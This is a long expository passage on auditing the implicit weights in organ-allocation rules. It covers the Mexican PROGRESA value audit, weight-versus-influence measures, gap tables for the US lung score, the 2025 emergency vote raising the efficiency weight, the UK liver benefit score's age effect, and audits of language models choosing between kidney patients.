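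The first step is to estimate how much each type of household benefits. Mexico had randomly assigned 320 villages to get the program early and 186 to get it later, so the researchers could compare the two groups. On average, the program raised consumption by about 16%, and indigenous households gained considerably more than others. The second step is to fit a rank-ordered logit to the program's ranking of 7,767 households, with the predicted benefits included.

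On its own, the ranking seemed to favor indigenous households strongly, with a coefficient of +0.606 on a logarithmic scale where zero means no preference. After the researchers accounted for benefits, the coefficient fell to −0.174, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.225 to −0.042. This corresponds to giving the same benefit about 16% less weight when it went to an indigenous household. The program still seemed to give extra weight to households that were poorer, larger or headed by someone with less education.

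The fall in the coefficient is more convincing than its negative sign. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only households' eligibility instead of the full ranking, the estimate for indigenous households was positive, but still smaller relative to the other weights than the estimate from the ranking alone. Leaving consumption out gave results close to those from the ranking alone. Larger benefits therefore seem to explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but we can't firmly establish from these data whether the program valued those households slightly more or slightly less than others.

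The method also needs at least one trait that affects how much people benefit but not how much the policy values them. The researchers used household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. In kidney allocation, tissue matching may not meet this requirement. A close match helps a kidney last without making the recipient more deserving, but matching is also related to ethnicity, which a policy might value or disfavor. An auditor who can't find a suitable trait can instead fix some of the values, for example by assuming that only life years matter, and then estimate how much the rule must value each group.

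Hospitals don't give out transplants at random, so auditors have to estimate the benefit by comparing patients who did and didn't get one, and those patients differ in other ways. Errors in these estimates distort the inferred weights. If the auditor overestimates how much older patients gain, the rule will appear to give them less weight than it does. The designers may also have used different forecasts from the auditor's. Their forecasts are better for inferring what they intended, but the most accurate ones better show the values their rule implies in practice.

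The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The residents' answers gave indigenous households a small positive weight, +0.065, close to the +0.062 that the method found for a revised poverty score from 2003. The same researchers, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, call this kind of analysis a "value audit" in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). They suggest that a local charity could carry one out on a proposed vaccine allocation, even without the policymakers' permission, and present the results at a public hearing.

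### Nominal weight and real influence

An auditor who recovers exactly the published weights may still find that an attribute has much more or less effect on the rankings than its weight suggests. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an attribute's influence by how much of the variation in scores would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value of that attribute:

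influence of attribute i = variance of the average score at each value of xᵢ / total variance of the scores

They give the example of a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9, or 78%, of the variation in the total. Rescaling all three to have the same variance corrects this but doesn't remove the effects of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. These figures add up to more than 100% because correlated attributes share some of their influence.

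Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in published indexes. In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrollment had a third of income's weight, but the two had almost the same influence, at 81% and 84%. Countries with high enrollment usually had high incomes too.

Attributes that are negatively correlated can cancel each other out. In one index of sustainability, two components had equal weights, but one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores and the other for less than a tenth. The same could happen in an allocation rule if the sickest patients tend to survive for less time after treatment. Suppose urgency and survival each have 40% of the weight and distance has 20%, all three vary by the same amount, and urgency and survival have a correlation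 of −0.6 with each other but none with distance. Distance then accounts for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% each for urgency and survival.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are wrong. If one lung candidate in 1,000 is a past donor and scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the five points for donation account for about 0.025% of the variance in scores. Yet they are worth about a year of predicted survival to a donor who gets them. Someone who wants past donors to have that much priority has no reason to object that donation rarely affects the list. Exchange rates show whether a rule makes the trades that people accepted, while influence shows which attributes most affect the list as a whole. A committee that says urgency and survival should be "equally important" needs to explain whether it means exchange rates or influence.

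Adjusting the weights to give each component its stated importance can also require negative weights. Paruolo and colleagues found this for four of the five indexes they tried to adjust. In an allocation rule, a negative weight on urgency would take points away from patients for being sicker.

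## Comparing recovered weights with endorsed ones

Once an auditor knows which weights a rule applies, the remaining question is whether people accepted them. The comparison has six steps:

1. Fix the endorsed weights and the tolerance.
2. Put both sets of weights on the same attributes and ranges.
3. Measure the differences.
4. Judge them against the tolerance.
5. Trace the cause of any mismatch.
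6. Report the result.

Suppose a hospital ranks kidney patients with a learned rule. Patient A scores 0.5 for urgency, 0.4 for survival and 0.9 for waiting time. Patient B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3.

| | Urgency | Survival | Waiting time | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed weights | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.565 | 0.485 |
| Recovered weights | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.490 | 0.530 |

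The endorsed weights put A first, but the learned rule gives the kidney to B.

### Fixing the standard before looking

The auditor should write down the accepted weights, the tolerance, the sample of patients and the groups to compare before recovering any weights. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to choose a standard to make the recovered weights pass or fail.

In the example, reviewers accepted every combination of weights with urgency between 35 and 45%, survival between 30 and 40%, and waiting time between 20 and 30%. All of these put A ahead of B. A's lead is smallest, at 0.04, when the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, so disagreement among the reviewers can't explain why the rule chose B.

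### Matching attributes and ranges

The reviewers approved weights for scales that run from 0 to 1,826 days (five years) of survival and from 0 to 10 years of waiting. The auditor's model produces coefficients of 4 for the full range of urgency, 5 for five years of survival and 0.1 for each year of waiting. Waiting can therefore add 1 point over ten years, and the shares are 40% for urgency, 50% for survival and 10% for waiting.

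But suppose one patient in the data has waited 20 years, and the auditor uses 20 years as the range. Waiting can then add up to 2 points, and the shares become 36%, 45% and 18%. Waiting time's share now seems to fall just below the accepted range, although the rule hasn't changed.

The two sets of weights also have to cover the same attributes. If the learned rule also counts distance, which the reviewers never discussed, the auditor should report the weight on distance separately as one that nobody endorsed. Rescaling the other three weights to add up to 100% would hide it.

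Sometimes only the relative sizes of recovered and endorsed weights can be compared. Björkegren and colleagues compared the weights implied by Mexico's PROGRESA cash program with those implied by residents' survey answers. Because the survey hadn't measured how much random error the answers contained, they had to rescale the residents' weights on consumption, schooling and health to the same average size as the policy's. The comparison could show whether residents gave health more weight relative to schooling than the policy did, but not whether they gave all three more weight.

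### Five measures of the gap

| Measure | Result in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 15 percentage points in the wrong place | Which trades between attributes changed |
| Exchange rates | A year of waiting falls from 130 days of survival to 37 | How many patients the change affects |
| Pairs ranked differently | 10.5% | Which patients lose |
| Agreement with fresh human answers | 79%, compared with 87% for the endorsed rule | An error on one attribute |
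| Effects on groups | One group goes from 1.5 points ahead to 3 behind | The cause |

The distance in the first row is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0 + 15 + 15)/2. It's easy to calculate, but it doesn't show that urgency's importance relative to the other criteria has changed, because urgency has 40% in both sets. A given gain in urgency is now worth 30% less relative to survival and two and a half times as much relative to waiting time.

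The two sets of weights imply different exchange rates between waiting time and predicted survival. Under the endorsed weights, a year of waiting adds 0.025 to the score and a day of predicted survival adds 0.35/1826, so a year of waiting is worth 130 days of survival. Under the recovered weights, it is worth 37 days. Patient A has waited six years longer than B but has a year less of predicted survival, so A should come first whenever a year of waiting is worth more than 61 days of survival.

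The auditor can estimate how often the two rules rank a pair of patients differently from the angle between their weights. The angle is 19 degrees, so if differences between patients are equally likely in every direction, the rules disagree on 19/180 of pairs, or about 11%. The share can differ for real patients. It rises to about 14% if the patients who have waited longest tend to have the worst survival prospects, with a correlation of −0.6, and falls to about 7% if urgency varies twice as much as the other two attributes. It is therefore better to run both rules on the hospital's own waiting list.

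Some of these disagreements are less serious than others, because the accepted combinations also order some pairs differently from one another. A stricter measure counts only the pairs that every accepted combination puts in one order and the learned rule puts in the opposite order. In the example, these are about 5.5% of pairs, including A and B.

New human answers can test the endorsed weights as well as the rule. If people side with the learned rule on most of the pairs where the two differ, the endorsed weights may be out of date. The auditor should report agreement for each attribute as well as the total, because a high overall score can hide a serious error. Dickerson and colleagues gave language models 14 choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. The choices of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, matched those of most people on age and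 drinking, but it chose patients with fewer dependents when most people chose those with more.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on a group. Suppose patients from one ethnic minority are harder to match, so their waiting rating is 0.2 higher on average, while their survival rating is 0.1 lower. The endorsed weights put them 1.5 points ahead of other patients on a 100-point scale, and the recovered weights put them 3 points behind. The effect of the change is the 4.5-point difference between the two rules, rather than the 3-point gap between the groups, because even the endorsed rule doesn't give the groups equal scores.

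Auditors can only check groups that appear in the data. For the first simulations of the new lung score, the analysts planned to report results by age, height, blood type, distance, diagnosis, ethnicity and gender, among other traits, according to OPTN minutes. They left out patients with many antibodies, who were among those the new score was meant to help, because hospitals didn't have to report antibody levels for lung candidates. Some hospitals also recorded low levels so that they would see every offer.

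Different measures of agreement between recovered and endorsed weights can lead to different conclusions. In 1999, PROGRESA's ranking implied that a given benefit was worth about half as much if the head of the household had finished middle school. The residents' median answer implied a reduction of only 6%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. For income, the residents' interval is so wide that it contains the policy's. Yet when Björkegren and colleagues simulated a program based on the residents' preferences, average consumption rose by only 1.4%, and missed school days fell from 0.169 to 0.162 per child each month. They describe the policy's weights on households as similar to the residents', which is fair for the average results but not for how the policy treated educated households.

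### How large a gap to tolerate

Part of any gap comes from sampling error. Suppose the endorsed figures were only averages from a 12-member committee, with a margin of error of five percentage points, and the auditor's estimates have a margin of three. The margin on the difference is

√(5² + 3²) = 5.8 percentage points

The 15-point gaps for survival and waiting time are well outside the tolerance. Checking three weights gives three chances of a false alarm, so a standard correction raises the tolerance to 7.1 points.

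The calculation is simpler if reviewers have approved a range. Because they chose the range rather than estimating it, only the auditor's margin of error matters. The recovered weight on waiting time could plausibly be as high as 13%, which is still below the approved minimum of 20%.

The tolerance can't be based on sampling error alone, though. With thousands of invented patients, sampling error shrinks almost to zero, and even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The reviewers should also say how large a difference would matter to them, preferably as an exchange rate. In the example, the combinations they accepted imply that a year of waiting is worth between 91 and 183 days of survival.

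Human answers need a different tolerance because people contradict themselves. In the repeated kidney surveys, people departed from their usual answer to disputed questions a share e of the time, about 13%. A rule that always matched a person's usual answer would agree with a new answer from that person 1 − e of the time, or 87%. Two answers from the same person would agree only (1 − e)² + e² of the time, or 77%.

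It may seem reasonable to pass any rule that agrees with people as often as they agree with themselves, but that standard is too lenient. If a rule contradicts a person's usual answer on a share q of the questions, its agreement with fresh answers is

(1 − e) − q(1 − 2e)

When e is 13%, a rule could be wrong on 13% of questions and still score 77%. The learned rule in the example is wrong on 10.5% and would score 79%, so it would pass a 77% threshold. The auditor should compare its score with 87% instead.

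Distinguishing 79% from 87% takes a fair number of answers. With 50 answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which is too wide. With 400, it is about three. Asking only about pairs on which the two rules disagree requires far fewer answers, because the endorsed rule should then match about 87% of them and the learned rule about 13%. These pairs are often close calls, though, so people may answer them less consistently.

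Disagreement between people lowers the limit further. In the human survey behind Dickerson and colleagues' 14 questions, 17.3% of answers went against the majority. Even a rule that always sided with the majority could match only 82.7% of the answers, so an auditor who required 90% agreement would fail every possible rule.

### A short test that any linear rule must pass

An auditor may not need to recover the weights at all. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the smallest set of questions that would show whether a robot's values match a person's. They compare it to a driving test, because the same questions should work for every candidate. They count a robot as aligned within ε if

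V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every starting situation s

where V* is the best result achievable by the person's own standards and V is the result of the robot's behavior. For exact alignment, ε is zero.

If the robot's values are a weighted sum, each question about two options tests one inequality. Suppose the person prefers the first option, and d lists its lead on each attribute. The robot gives the right answer only if

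w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0

where the w's are the robot's weights. As in adaptive questioning, each inequality rules out some of the possible weights, and together they enclose the acceptable ones. Many questions turn out to be redundant because any weights that pass the others must pass them too. A computer can find and remove these by linear programming.

For the kidney rule, six questions are enough to check the whole accepted range. Each compares two invented patients, and the rule should favor the first.

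| What the question checks | First patient's lead on urgency | On survival | On waiting | Learned rule's score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency above 35% | +0.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Urgency below 45% | −0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Survival above 30% | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Survival below 40% | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Waiting above 20% | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
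| Waiting below 30% | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.20 |

The learned rule fails the two questions with negative differences. The test omits the choice between A and B because any rule that passes all six questions also puts A first. The inequalities have to be strict, or a rule with weights of zero would pass.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds and in a driving simulator. In one simple world, two questions were enough to check any robot that met their assumptions. In the simulator, they built tests from a simulated person's preferences, leaving out questions on which the options were nearly tied. The best tests classified every set of weights correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Inconsistent answers may explain part of the drop, because a test built on a mistaken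 answer will reject aligned rules.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the robot always chooses what its own weights favor and that those weights apply to attributes it shares with the tester. A rule with the endorsed weights and an extra 20-point penalty for wheelchair users would pass all six questions, because none of the invented patients uses a wheelchair. A tiered rule could also pass if none of the pairs crossed the relevant tier boundary. Brown and colleagues also found that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch what a robot does, because the robot might act differently next time. This is less of a problem for software that always gives the same output for the same patients.

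An auditor with a working copy of the rule can submit thousands of pairs with almost no effort, so a short test saves little. The short test is more useful as a quick check after every software update, or when a supplier limits the number of queries. A supplier who knows the questions could adjust the rule to pass the test, so the auditor should add some random pairs each time.

### The transplant network's gap table

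The American transplant network made this kind of comparison in October 2020, before designing the new lung score. Alcorn compared the weights that Stewart and colleagues had estimated from the old policy's rankings with the results of rating exercises by the committee and the community.

| Attribute | Old policy | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Post-transplant survival | 3% | 10% | 19% |
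| Candidate's age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Past organ donation | – | 9% | 11% |
| Total | 100% | 91% | 98% |

The totals are not in the original. Rounding six figures can change a total by at most three points, so it could explain the community's 98% but not the committee's 91%.

The missing nine points almost certainly belong to candidate biology. The same document says the committee gave 54% of the weight to equity and 46% to utility. Urgency, survival and efficiency add up to 46%, so they must be the utility attributes. Age and past donation account for 35 of equity's 54 points, which leaves 19 for biology.

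The exchange rates support this. According to OPTN minutes, the highest antibody level gave a patient as much priority as being 3,960 nautical miles closer under the committee's weights, and 3,275 under the community's. The ratio of biology to efficiency was therefore about 1.21 times as high for the committee. The community's ratio was 18 to 10 and the committee's efficiency weight was 9%, so the committee's biology weight should be about 9 × 1.21 × 18/10, or 19.6%. If it had been 10%, the antibody advantage would have been worth only about 2,000 nautical miles. Biology's weight was 18.5% in an earlier round, according to OPTN's *Thoracic Organ Transplantation Committee Continuous Distribution of Lungs Workgroup Meeting Summary* (2020).

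The correction matters because the printed figure suggests that the community gave nearly twice as much weight as the committee to patients who are hard to match. With the corrected figure of 19%, the two differ by only one percentage point. They disagreed mainly over urgency and survival, partly because they understood "survival" differently.

In other rows, the columns measure different things. The old policy's 5% for biology covers only whether the blood types were identical or merely compatible, while the other two columns include antibodies and height. In the age row, when the donor was an adult, the old policy's 4% counted against children under 12, while the 26% and 22% favored everyone under 18.

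The range problem is most serious for proximity, whose 81% depends on including candidates thousands of miles away. Staff at a meeting recorded by OPTN thought 81% was still the right figure to compare with the rating exercises. That would be true if participants had imagined the whole country when they rated efficiency, but nobody had given them a range. A shorter range would also reduce the 9% and 10%, so recalculating only the old policy's share wouldn't make the columns comparable.

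No plausible choice of range or correction to the table would close the large gap on proximity. Under the old policy, one more expected day of life after a transplant counted as much as being 0.6 nautical miles closer, compared with 17 miles under the committee's weights and 30 under the community's. For one fewer expected day on the waiting list, the old policy's figure was 1.2 miles, also a small fraction of the committee's and community's figures.

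The difference between the committee and the community is much less certain. With biology corrected, their weights differ by about 13 percentage points. Eight days after seeing the table, the committee discussed the comparisons and repeated the exercise, and its weights moved by ten points. Part of this change was deliberate, because staff had suggested counting only past lung donors instead of all past organ donors. But a single round of answers was clearly too imprecise to treat the whole difference as disagreement.

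No one had endorsed these weights yet, either. In the second round, the committee's weight on efficiency fell to 6%, although several members had just warned about the cost of longer flights. According to OPTN, staff pointed out that a 6% weight would mean sending lungs across the country for a 15-point difference on the old 100-point medical score. One member said the committee probably didn't want a weight that low. The committee then asked for simulations with efficiency at 6%, 11% and 40%, and eventually chose 10%. The gap table was good evidence that the old policy needed to change, but it would have been a poor source for the new weights.

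### Tracing the cause and reporting it

A mismatch can come from the audit itself, so the auditor should start by checking totals, signs and ranges. The auditor should then check the rule's code, input data and predictions and, for a learned rule, what its training rewarded.

The recovered weights can help rule out some explanations for a mismatch. Suppose a programmer had stretched the kidney rule's waiting scale from 10 years to 25. Each year would then count for 40% of what it should, and the weights over the approved range would be 47% for urgency, 41% for survival and 12% for waiting time. Urgency would still outweigh survival, but the recovered weights have survival ahead, so a stretched scale can't be the whole explanation. The auditor might then find that the developers had trained the rule to maximize years of life, which rewards survival and gives no credit for waiting. Retraining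 it with the endorsed objective would show whether that was the cause.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, describe the possibility that policymakers have the right values but are wrong about who benefits. If they overestimated how long patients with diabetes survive after a transplant, an auditor with better forecasts would conclude that the rule favored those patients. The remedy would be to correct the forecast and leave the weights alone. If two attributes nearly always move together, an apparent mismatch on either may also reflect only imprecise estimates.

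Some gaps have an innocent explanation. An auditor who compared today's lung score with the 2021 weights would find more weight on distance, because the network's board has since raised it. The audit report should still mention the gap, the decision that caused it, and any evidence that stakeholders supported that decision.

The report should state its main finding in units that patients and reviewers can judge. For the kidney rule, it could read: "The rule treats a year of waiting as worth 37 days of predicted survival. Reviewers accepted 91 to 183 days." The report should then give the number of patients on the current list whose position changes and the effects on each group. It should also give the tolerance, the date the auditor fixed it, and any explanations the auditor couldn't rule out.

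The hospital can respond by correcting the rule or by asking the reviewers to reconsider. The reviewers may decide, after seeing the results, that they prefer the learned rule's emphasis on survival. The hospital should record that as a new endorsement with its own date and reasons, and the original audit should still show that the rule failed.

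## What checks of allocation systems in use have found

### The lung score and blood type O

The first mismatch in the American lung score appeared within months of its launch in March 2023. The designers wanted to help patients whose biology makes them hard to match, such as those with blood type O. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients of every blood type can accept type O lungs. Before the launch, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated six versions of the score in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (2022) and projected that the transplant rate for type O candidates would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93.

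Instead, the rate fell. In a May 2026 comment to HRSA, Neeraj Sinha attributes the drop to the end of priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor, an effect the simulations had underestimated. Under the old tiers, type O patients in each distance zone got offers of type O lungs before other compatible patients, but under the new score, a sicker type A patient could come first.

The problem was visible in the published formulas, which gave type O patients only 0.455 of the 5 points for blood type, equivalent to 33 days of predicted survival after transplant. In September 2023, the network rescaled the points so that type O patients received all 5, equivalent to a year. Their transplant rate then improved, according to Sinha. The nominal weight stayed at 5, so an auditor who compared only the written weights would have seen no change.

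The correction didn't remove the disparity. In October 2025, the lung committee planned to change the priority for blood type again, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). In its simulations, a larger weight on blood type left total waiting-list deaths and median travel distance about the same, and a better rating scale could reduce the disparities further. Five weeks later, the network's board cut the weight on blood type to 4.7% as part of a change made for another reason.

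However, the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early national and multicenter analyses found higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality under the new score.

### Lungs that went to patients out of order

The second problem was that the organizations placing lungs didn't always follow the ranking. An organ procurement organization, the regional agency that recovers organs and arranges offers, is supposed to work down the list. In allocation out of sequence, it places the organ with someone before their turn. According to OPTN's meeting record, an HRSA representative told the lung committee that about 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. The published weights don't fully determine who gets these lungs.

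The new score may have made the list harder to work through. According to OPTN (2025), the number of transplant centers on each list had risen by 50% since the launch. One committee member said that after the first notification, each center has an hour to reply and then 30 minutes for each of its patients in turn, so going through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours. The committee's vice chair thought that some agencies faced with a long list skip ahead to place the lung sooner. Another member argued that some skipping is necessary to prevent lungs from going unused.

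HRSA's preliminary analyses from October 2025 linked the rise in skipping to the 2023 score. Its representative said compliance had declined in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation substantially, and that allocation had changed little in the West. This regional pattern is better evidence than the national trend, because a cause that affected the whole country equally would not explain it. It still doesn't show why agencies skipped patients. HRSA's explanation was that local centers had grown and were easier to place organs with, but one member objected that HRSA had no data to support this.

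Compliance had also improved by the time the board voted, with skipping down almost to its level before the new score, according to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025). Board members discussed whether agencies were behaving better only because they knew they were being watched. If so, the improvement might not last, but it would show that enforcement could work without changing the weights.

### The emergency vote of November 2025

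In October 2025, the board directed the lung committee to look for changes that would reduce skipping. The committee reviewed its first simulations of a higher efficiency weight on October 30 (OPTN 2025, minutes). The board then asked for a policy proposal in time for its November 20 meeting (OPTN 2025). On November 17, the committee considered three options, each with a new distance scale.

| Option | Distance scale | Efficiency weight | Simulated results |
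|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | Lungs travel about 100 miles less; deaths on the waiting list stay stable |
| 2 | Points fall to 25% over the same distances | 15% | Lungs travel about 100 miles less; deaths rise slightly, within the margin of error; smallest loss for children |
| 3 | As option 2, with full points out to 100 miles | 10% | Lungs travel about 100 miles less; deaths begin to rise |

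Options 1 and 2 also reduced the median number of centers among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14, and option 3 reduced it to 15. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients warned about the shortest candidates, who already have low transplant rates and are mostly women. Short women with blood type O are at a disadvantage because of both their height and their blood type.

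All 12 members who voted wanted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained. Patient groups have since described the committee's opposition as unanimous, which matches the recorded votes. But the 15% figure also came from the committee, which considered it the least harmful option.

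Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to increase the weight from 10% to 15%, reducing the other attributes' weights proportionally by a total of five percentage points. It used emergency powers that let it act before asking for public comment. The change would expire 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopted, amended or replaced it.

HRSA's representatives had argued for action, telling the committee that allocation should be orderly rather than arbitrary, that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and that the network's growing legal costs were using up money meant for patients. They considered the projected rise in deaths partly speculative, because it was small and the model used data from 2024, when agencies were often ignoring the list. This criticism of the simulations is fair, but it also applies to the projected benefits. HRSA says only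 that the change should shorten journeys, simplify allocation and improve compliance, and that it won't eliminate skipping.

The registry's representative said the change could backfire by increasing skipping. If short patients and those with type O blood had less access to lungs, their hospitals would look for other ways to get them.

The plan was to make the change and correct it if problems appeared. HRSA's representative expected useful data in about two months. That might be enough time to measure compliance, but not deaths. In the 2022 simulations, when urgency and post-transplant survival counted equally, 260 patients died on the waiting list over two years with a 10% efficiency weight and 269 with a 15% weight. At those rates, about 22 patients would die in two months with the 10% weight, and raising it to 15% would add less than one death. The registry's representative made a similar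 point, and added that patients who wait longer may reach their transplant in much worse condition without appearing in the mortality figures.

### What the new efficiency weight changed

HRSA lists the old and new weights. The last row converts the efficiency weight into days of predicted survival after transplant.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 25 | 23.61 |
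| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |
| Full range of efficiency, in days of survival | 730 | 1,160 |

The weight on survival fell only from 25 points to 23.6, but the weight on efficiency rose from 10 to 15, so efficiency's weight relative to survival increased by 59%. The best possible distance rating used to make up for two fewer years of predicted survival after transplant, and now makes up for more than three.

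In the opening example of two lung candidates, the new weights alone would reduce Ruth's lead over Omar from four points to three. The proposal also replaces the two old distance scales with a single one. On the scale the committee chose as its fallback, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor would get a quarter of the efficiency points. That is 11.25 points fewer than a patient very near the donor would get, a difference equivalent to 870 days of predicted survival.

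Shrinking the other weights in proportion reduced the priority of hard-to-match patients and children, even though it can seem neutral. Sinha wanted the board to restore the old weights, and argued that if it kept the 15%, the points should come entirely from the bonus for children, which would fall from 20 to 15. This would protect patients with type O but disadvantage children, and simulations alone can't determine which of the two approaches is fairer.

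A 2026 study in *CHEST* examined how the new policy affected individual rankings. According to the trade magazine RT, researchers from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University analyzed 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centers and estimated how many compatible donors each center could effectively draw on, allowing for distance. Even under the old weights, centers in the West had about 30% fewer of these donors than centers in the Midwest. In the researchers' model, the new policy reduced the number of these donors in every region and widened the gaps between regions. Of the candidates ranked in the top ten under the old weights, 23.9% fell out of the top ten, and patients with biological barriers such as type O blood lost the most priority.

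The widening gap between regions is more serious than the fall in every region. The policy doesn't change the number of donor lungs, so the overall fall mainly means that each center has a weaker claim on distant lungs. A patient who drops from tenth place to twelfth may also lose little if the first few hospitals refuse the lung. But the 23.9% figure shows that a change of a few points affects many rankings, including some near the front of the queue.

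The committee's simulations had shown little change in the type O transplant rate, while the study measured patients' places on the lists. Both results can be right, because a patient can drop several places on many lists and still get a transplant eventually. The simulations could also be wrong about type O, as an earlier set had been. Maryam Valapour, one of the *CHEST* researchers, also attended the November meeting for the registry, so she was not new to the dispute.

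### Where the lung dispute stands

In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked the network and HRSA to explain why the board had overridden its experts and when the public could comment. They also argued that skipping had largely resolved itself. The change took effect on May 7, 2026, according to another comment submitted to HRSA. Sinha argues that the change was not an emergency, because the board could wait almost six months to introduce it.

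Public comments closed on July 3, the deadline given by the Lung Transplant Foundation. Penn's lung transplant program told HRSA that day that it supported further evaluation of the score but didn't think there was enough evidence for the change. The two directors at Tampa General Hospital who objected on behalf of older patients also noted that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. The Lung Transplant Foundation has since joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in campaigning against the policy.

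The new weights are still provisional. HRSA describes them as in effect while the proposal goes through the formal process. If the 12 months run from May 7, the weights will expire in May 2027 unless the board acts. For now, an auditor can treat 15% as the nominal weight but not as an endorsed one, because the committee rejected the change after seeing the projections and the public could comment only after the new weights were in use.

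### How the UK liver score favors older patients

In 2018, the United Kingdom began offering many livers from deceased donors according to a transplant benefit score. The score has no explicit weights for urgency or survival. It predicts how long a patient will live with and without a transplant, and puts the patient with the largest difference first:

benefit = expected days alive with a transplant − expected days alive without one

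Both predictions count only the next five years, or 1,826 days. This limit can have the same effect as giving younger patients a negative weight, although nobody chose such a weight and the aim was to gain as many years of life as possible. Suppose Maya, who is 30, will live two years without a transplant and 25 with one, while George, who is 65, will live one year without a transplant and 12 with one.

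| Years counted | Maya gains | George gains | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | George |
| 15 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Maya |
| Whole life | 25 − 2 = 23 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Maya |

The first row ignores 20 of Maya's years and seven of George's. Her longer survival without a transplant still counts against her in full.

Attia, Webb and colleagues tested the score in a modeling study, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (*The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, 2024). They used the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, with synthetic data for the remaining inputs. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard measures, but the score predicted nearly twice as much benefit for the older group.

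| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups have almost the same predicted survival with a transplant, because most recipients in both live for most of the five years. Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without one. The study points to two possible problems. The five-year horizon leaves out the extra years that younger patients could gain later, and the model may exaggerate how much sooner older patients die without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make these predictions inaccurate.

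Each problem needs a different remedy. A longer horizon would give younger patients credit for later years, but statisticians would have to predict survival further ahead with less data. A better model of survival without a transplant could correct the second problem but not the first. Even if the predictions were accurate, officials would still have to decide whether a year of life in the distant future should count as much as one in the next five years.

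Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, and their colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in its first two years (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Patients also survived longer after joining the list than under the old system. These are good reasons not to go back to it, but they don't answer the objection about age. Total deaths can fall while younger patients wait longer, and a comparison of short-term survival leaves out the same later years that the score leaves out.

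The American lung score also counts only the first five years of survival after transplant, but older patients can still lose points under it. Many lung recipients die within five years, so the model can still distinguish patients who are likely to survive that long from those who aren't. An auditor therefore has to test the rule on patients of different ages, because the number of years counted isn't enough to show which age group will benefit.

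### Language models choosing between kidney patients

Researchers have also audited general-purpose language models, which some clinicians and patients consult for medical advice. The two main studies asked models to make simplified choices between kidney patients, and neither examined a system that allocates real organs. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, who also worked on that study, tested a newer set of models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026).

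| Developer | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | V4 Flash, V4 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout |

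Newer models have superseded every model in the first column. By December 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had successors. The results are more useful as examples of what to test for than as a description of current models.

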